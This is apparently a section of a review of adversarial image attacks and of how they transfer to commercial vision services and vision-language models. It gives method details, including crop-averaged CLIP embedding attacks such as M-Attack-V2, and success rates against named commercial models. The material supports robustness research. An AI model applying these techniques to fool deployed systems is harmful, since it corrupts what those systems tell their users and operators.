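Two papers that report attacks on "ResNet-50" may have used networks with different weights, because Torchvision, a standard source of pretrained networks, has released new ResNet weights. These were trained with stronger augmentation and are more robust than the old ones. Wang and colleagues advise using the new weights. Software updates can also alter a test. Petrov and Hospedales ran Inception networks on 224-pixel images, which later versions of their library no longer allowed.

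An attack's name doesn't reliably identify the algorithm a paper describes. Jin and colleagues print BIM's formula with ε as the size of every step and no clipping. Taken literally, ten steps at ε = 16 could move a pixel by 160 levels. Djilani and colleagues describe MI-FGSM as PGD with momentum, though it has no random start. Petrov and Hospedales define Carlini-Wagner's penalty with softmax outputs instead of logits, and an attack implemented that way would be much weaker. A paper's code is often more reliable than its formulas for determining which attack was run.

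### The five attacks compared

The percentages in this table come from the 2026 benchmark, and the transfer average excludes the surrogate. The PGD and Carlini-Wagner entries summarise studies with different settings, so they indicate a rough position, not a measured rank.

| Attack | Gradient computations per image | Strength on its own model | Transfer to other models | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
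| FGSM | 1 | Weak: 49% at 16/255 | Moderate: 29% | A cheap baseline, or a first test against defences that clean the image |
| BIM | Usually 10 | Very strong: 99.6% | Weak when used alone: 22% | A simple base for testing additions, or an attack on a close copy of the target |
| PGD | About 10 to 100 per start | Very strong, especially with restarts | Similar to BIM on ImageNet; strong on CIFAR-10 and in the intrusion-detection study | Adversarial training and white-box testing |
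| MI-FGSM | Usually 10 | Very strong: 99.9% | Best of the three in the benchmark: 33% | The default back-end for transfer, preferably with several surrogates or altered inputs |
| Carlini-Wagner | Hundreds to 200,000 | Very strong, with small L2 changes | Poor at κ = 0; sometimes close to PGD at high κ | Measuring how small a change can fool a model, and testing defences that hide gradients |

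## Results on cloud vision services and vision-language models

In most laboratory comparisons, the surrogate and the target use the same list of classes, so it is easy to check whether the target is wrong. A commercial image service returns its own labels, often several at once, and a vision-language model outputs sentences. Researchers who attack these targets must first decide what counts as success, and the transfer rates they report depend on that decision.

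### Four commercial image services

Mao and colleagues sent adversarial images to Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. They made 36,000 adversarial images by attacking 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes under 180 settings each. They also tested gender recognition from faces, which Google did not offer. Their perturbation budget was 0.1 on a 0–1 scale, or about 25 brightness levels, which they admit leaves some mild visible noise.

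AWS labeled one picture of a baseball "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. Scoring only the top label would count this as an error. For a picture of the digit zero, AWS returned "Text", "Number" and "Symbol", none of which identifies the digit.

Mao and colleagues reviewed each service's labels for the clean photographs and listed by hand the acceptable ones for each class. They ignored labels with less than 50% confidence on Google and AWS, and less than 10% on Alibaba and Baidu, whose scores run lower. They then measured two rates. The misclassification rate is the share of adversarial images for which the service returns no acceptable label for the true class. The matching rate is the share for which it returns an acceptable label for the surrogate's wrong class. An image can count towards both rates or neither, and if the service lists both the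 right and the wrong class, the image counts only towards the matching rate.

The misclassification rate, averaged over the ResNet settings, was 23.2% on Google, 19.3% on Baidu, 7.1% on AWS and 6.4% on Alibaba. Matching rates ranged from 2.9% on Baidu to 10.0% on Google. Mao and colleagues advise against ranking the services by these figures, which depend on the ten classes, the label lists and the thresholds. The rates also include any mistakes the services would have made on the clean photographs.

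### What the regression estimates

To separate the attack from everything else, Mao and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the ResNet results:

rate = service + attack + pretraining + training data + error

The regression adds each term on the right when its condition applies. The attack terms are measured relative to UAP, a single perturbation built from many DeepFool perturbations and added to every image. A coefficient of 7.3 for FGSM means that its misclassification rate was 7.3 percentage points higher than UAP's, with the other conditions equal.

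Every attack ran on the same 18 ResNet surrogates against the same four services. Because this design is balanced, each regression coefficient equals the attack's average rate minus UAP's. The table gives these differences in percentage points. The last column comes from a separate test with VGG surrogates. "BIM" is the attack that Mao and colleagues call PGD, and R+FGSM takes a random step before the FGSM step.

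| Attack | Misclassification, ResNet | Matching, ResNet | Misclassification, VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | +7.3 | +2.1 | +20.2 |
| BIM | +0.3 | +2.0 | +4.8 |
| R+FGSM | 0.0 | +2.4 | +7.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner | −4.7 | −2.6 | −1.6 |
| DeepFool | −5.0 | +1.5 | −2.1 |

The standard errors are about half a point for the ResNet columns and two points for VGG, so BIM's 0.3 is indistinguishable from zero. The coefficients imply average misclassification rates of roughly 21% for FGSM, 14% for BIM and 9% for Carlini-Wagner.

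Single-step attacks therefore outperformed iterative ones on real services, as they had on ImageNet networks in the laboratory. The two attacks that aim for the least likely class differed in the same way, with +7.8 for the single-step version and +0.2 for the iterative one. FGSM also led BIM by two to four points on gender recognition. But the two had almost the same matching rate, so FGSM was better at removing the correct label but no better at making the service repeat the surrogate's mistake.

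Carlini-Wagner's low score is less informative. The attack fooled the surrogates every time, but Mao and colleagues ran it as a targeted attack with κ = 0, and they acknowledge that a larger κ might suit an attacker better.

The choice of attack mattered more than any other choice open to the attacker. Adding it to the regression raised the share of variation explained from 65.6% to 89.9%, while adding the surrogate's depth explained nothing further. Pretraining the surrogate lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points but raised the matching rate by 2.0, so its effect can't be explained simply by the surrogate becoming more like the targets.

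### Confidence and perturbation size

Mao and colleagues also tested whether κ, the surrogate's logit margin in favour of the wrong class, predicts transfer. They measured this margin for adversarial images from all the attacks and sorted the images into five groups. Success on the services did not clearly rise with the margin (p = 0.30), but it did rise with the gap between the same two classes' softmax probabilities (p = 0.002), which is less sensitive to the scale of a network's logits.

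They then raised κ in the attack itself. With one surrogate, the attack produced about a quarter fewer usable images within the iteration limit at κ = 200 than at κ = 60, and transfer to AWS did not improve. Carlini and Wagner's gains on MNIST came between 0 and 40, so the two results don't conflict. A high κ is therefore an unreliable way to improve transfer, and an attacker can't tell in advance how high is enough.

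Perturbation size was a better predictor of misclassification. The correlation between an attack's L2 norm and its misclassification rate exceeded 0.8, compared with only 0.41 for the L-infinity norm. The part of the L-infinity norm that the L2 norm doesn't predict had a slightly negative correlation with the misclassification rate. However, most of the attacks had the same L-infinity cap of 0.1 and the iterative ones reached it, so the L-infinity norm hardly varied, which tends to hide a correlation.

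In a follow-up experiment, they moved every pixel value up or down at random by exactly 0.1, repeating this up to 1,000 times per image until the surrogate made a mistake. The resulting images, made without any gradient, had misclassification rates of 39.1% on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Alibaba and 16.5% on AWS. The average is 29%, above the 21% implied for FGSM, whose changes are about as large.

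Selection may explain part of this, because random noise is most likely to fool the surrogate on photographs that are already hard to classify, and Mao and colleagues found that attacks starting from such photographs transfer better. Still, much of the damage at this budget may come from noise itself. The regression has no random-noise baseline, so it doesn't show how much of FGSM's lead comes from its direction and how much from changing nearly every pixel by the full amount.

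### From logits to embeddings

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which the language model takes as input. The model has no fixed set of classes, so an attacker has no class logits to raise or lower. Attackers instead use public encoders as surrogates, most often CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings.

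Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, set out the two objectives that later work builds on. Their attack goes by the name AttackVLM. Let f be the image encoder, g the text encoder and c the sentence the attacker wants the model to produce:

- image to text: maximise f(x′) · g(c)
- image to image: maximise f(x′) · f(h(c)), where h(c) is a picture of c from a text-to-image generator

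Both problems have a fixed perturbation budget, and Zhao, Pang and colleagues solved them with 100 steps of PGD at ε = 8. The attack computes the gradient of a similarity instead of a cross-entropy, but the PGD update is unchanged.

With embeddings scaled to length 1, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them. If u is the adversarial image's embedding and v the target's, the gradient with respect to the encoder's output is proportional to

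v − (u · v) u

The gradient's length is the sine of the angle between the two embeddings, so it shrinks as they line up. This doesn't affect sign steps, just as the saturation of cross-entropy doesn't. The objective also contains no rival classes, which makes no difference to BIM, PGD and MI-FGSM, but Carlini-Wagner would need some replacement for its logit margin.

Image-to-text matching did better than image-to-image matching on the surrogate but worse on the targets. On one CLIP model, image-to-text matching raised the similarity between the picture and the target sentence from 0.14 to 0.57, while image-to-image matching raised it to only 0.30. The next table shows how similar the targets' answers were to the target sentence.

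| Target | Clean image | Image to text | Image to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |

Image-to-image matching transferred better than image-to-text matching to all six models, and Zhao, Pang and colleagues suspect that image-to-text matching overfits. Neither objective had much effect on LLaVA or Img2Prompt. The image-to-text results for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical under all five text encoders used for scoring, so one row is probably a copy of the other. All six are open models from 2023 or earlier, and the scores are similarities, not success rates.

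*Chain of Attack* (2024) found that making a large model say something unrelated to the picture is much easier than making it describe a picture the attacker has chosen. Some papers therefore define success differently. For example, in its classification and question-answering tests, *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) counts correct answers that become incorrect. The next two attacks, M-Attack and its successor, are targeted.

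### M-Attack

AttackVLM almost never works on commercial models. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), it had a 2% success rate against GPT-4o, compared with 95% for the paper's own method, M-Attack.

M-Attack's main change is to crop the adversarial image at random. At each step, it takes a crop covering between half and all of the image, enlarges it to full size, and increases its similarity to a crop of the target image, averaged over three CLIP encoders. It updates the image with BIM, using 300 steps and a budget of 16. Li, Zhao and colleagues say PGD or Carlini-Wagner could also be used.

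Without any cropping, the attack achieved the highest similarity on the surrogates and the lowest success rate on the commercial models. This fits the familiar pattern in which stronger white-box attacks transfer less well, although here both versions used the same steps and differed only in the objective.

Li, Zhao and colleagues scored each attack by having the target model describe the adversarial image and the target image, then having a language model rate how similar the two descriptions were. They counted a rating above 0.3 as a success. They also checked the descriptions against keywords that people had written for each target image. On GPT-4o, 82% of descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords, 54% matched at least half and 13% matched all of them. Many of the attacks counted in the 95% success rate therefore conveyed only the gist of the target image.

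M-Attack's other results were 95% on GPT-4.5, 94% on o1, 78% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all five as their makers' leading systems.

### Results on 2026 models

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in M-Attack's gradients. The gradients from two successive crops are nearly perpendicular, even when the crops share most of their pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into a fixed grid of patches, so a shift of a few pixels changes the contents of every patch and the direction of the gradient.

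Their successor, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of ten crops at each step. If g_k is the gradient from crop k, σ² its variance and ρ the average correlation between the crops' deviations from the mean, the variance of the average over K crops is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

Averaging the gradients from several crops removes most of what is specific to one crop and keeps what the crops share. M-Attack-V2 also targets two extra images that resemble the target image, adds momentum, and uses four CLIP encoders with different patch sizes.

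The next table gives success rates on 100 image pairs with a perturbation budget of 16. The AttackVLM results are for the best of three surrogates. In the last column, the surrogates also include a small vision-language model and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone.

| Target | AttackVLM | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, more surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2% | 40% | 60% | 73% |
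| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3% | 40% | 61% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 24% | 76% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 85% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 5% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2% | 88% | 95% | 99% |

GPT-6 Astra already has a successor in GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google has released Gemini 4. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is still current.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes targeted transfer to advanced closed models as still limited. This fits the GPT-6 results, but hardly those for the other three models, where the best attacks nearly always succeed.

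Newer models are not reliably harder to fool. M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The earlier study used GPT-4o to judge success and the later one used GPT-6.1 Sol. A difference in how strict the judges were could explain the fall or the rise, but not both.

Small differences in the table mean little because the exact rates aren't reliable. At what appear to be the same settings, M-Attack-V2 scored 76% on GPT-6 Luna in this comparison and 58% in two others in the same paper. Its lead over M-Attack is solid, however. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, it scored 53% on GPT-6 Astra, 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 61% on GPT-6 Luna, compared with 26% to 32% for M-Attack.

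The leading attack also needs more computation. With 300 steps, ten crops and four encoders, it makes 12,000 backward passes through an encoder, while M-Attack makes 900. Zhao, Li and colleagues show that their attack with 100 steps beats M-Attack with 500, but it still needs more passes at those settings.

The perturbation budget matters as much as it does for classifiers. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% to 51% of pairs on the GPT-6 models at ε = 8, and on 13% to 20% at ε = 4. Grok 4.7 was much more vulnerable, with success rates of 98% at ε = 8 and 57% at ε = 4. In a small study, people who knew that some images were altered picked out 42% of the adversarial images at ε = 16 and 27% at ε = 8.

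Cleaning the image reliably stops the attack only if the cleaning is heavy. On three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded 68% to 97% of the time after JPEG compression. Light cleaning with DiffPure reduced the success rates to between 20% and 72%, and heavy cleaning reduced them to 8% or less. But heavy cleaning nearly redraws the picture, so it may also remove details that honest users need.

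### Swapping the optimiser

M-Attack-V2 normally moves the image with Adam, clipping to the budget after each step. Zhao, Li and colleagues also tried plain sign steps, which they label FGSM but which amount to BIM when repeated, and MI-FGSM. They kept the rest of the attack the same:

| Update | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 (extended thinking) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 99% | 67% | 97% |
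| Sign steps | 98% | 46% | 90% |
| MI-FGSM | 96% | 57% | 87% |

Adam is best on all three models, but by a large margin only on Claude 3.7. Momentum adds 11 points to plain sign steps there and loses two or three on the other models, which could easily be chance with 100 image pairs. On ImageNet classifiers, momentum had roughly doubled BIM's transfer rate. It probably helps less here because the attack already averages its gradient over ten crops and four encoders before each update.

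In a separate test, removing momentum from the full attack lowered success from 58% to 46% on GPT-6 Luna but raised it from 68% to 70% on GPT-6 Astra, so the benefit of momentum again depends on the target.

The choice of surrogates mattered much more than the update rule. When Zhao, Li and colleagues used only two encoders at a time, success on Claude 3.7 ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the pair. The best pair for Claude, two CLIP encoders with 32-by-32-pixel patches, was the worst of the four pairs for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

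Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, still use the older approach of MI-FGSM with an ordinary classifier as the surrogate, rather than an embedding attack. They change the image's perspective at random before computing each gradient, which raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 13.7% to 49.3% in untargeted attacks from a ResNet-50 on ConViT, a vision transformer. They report that their attack also outperforms competing attacks on multimodal language models.
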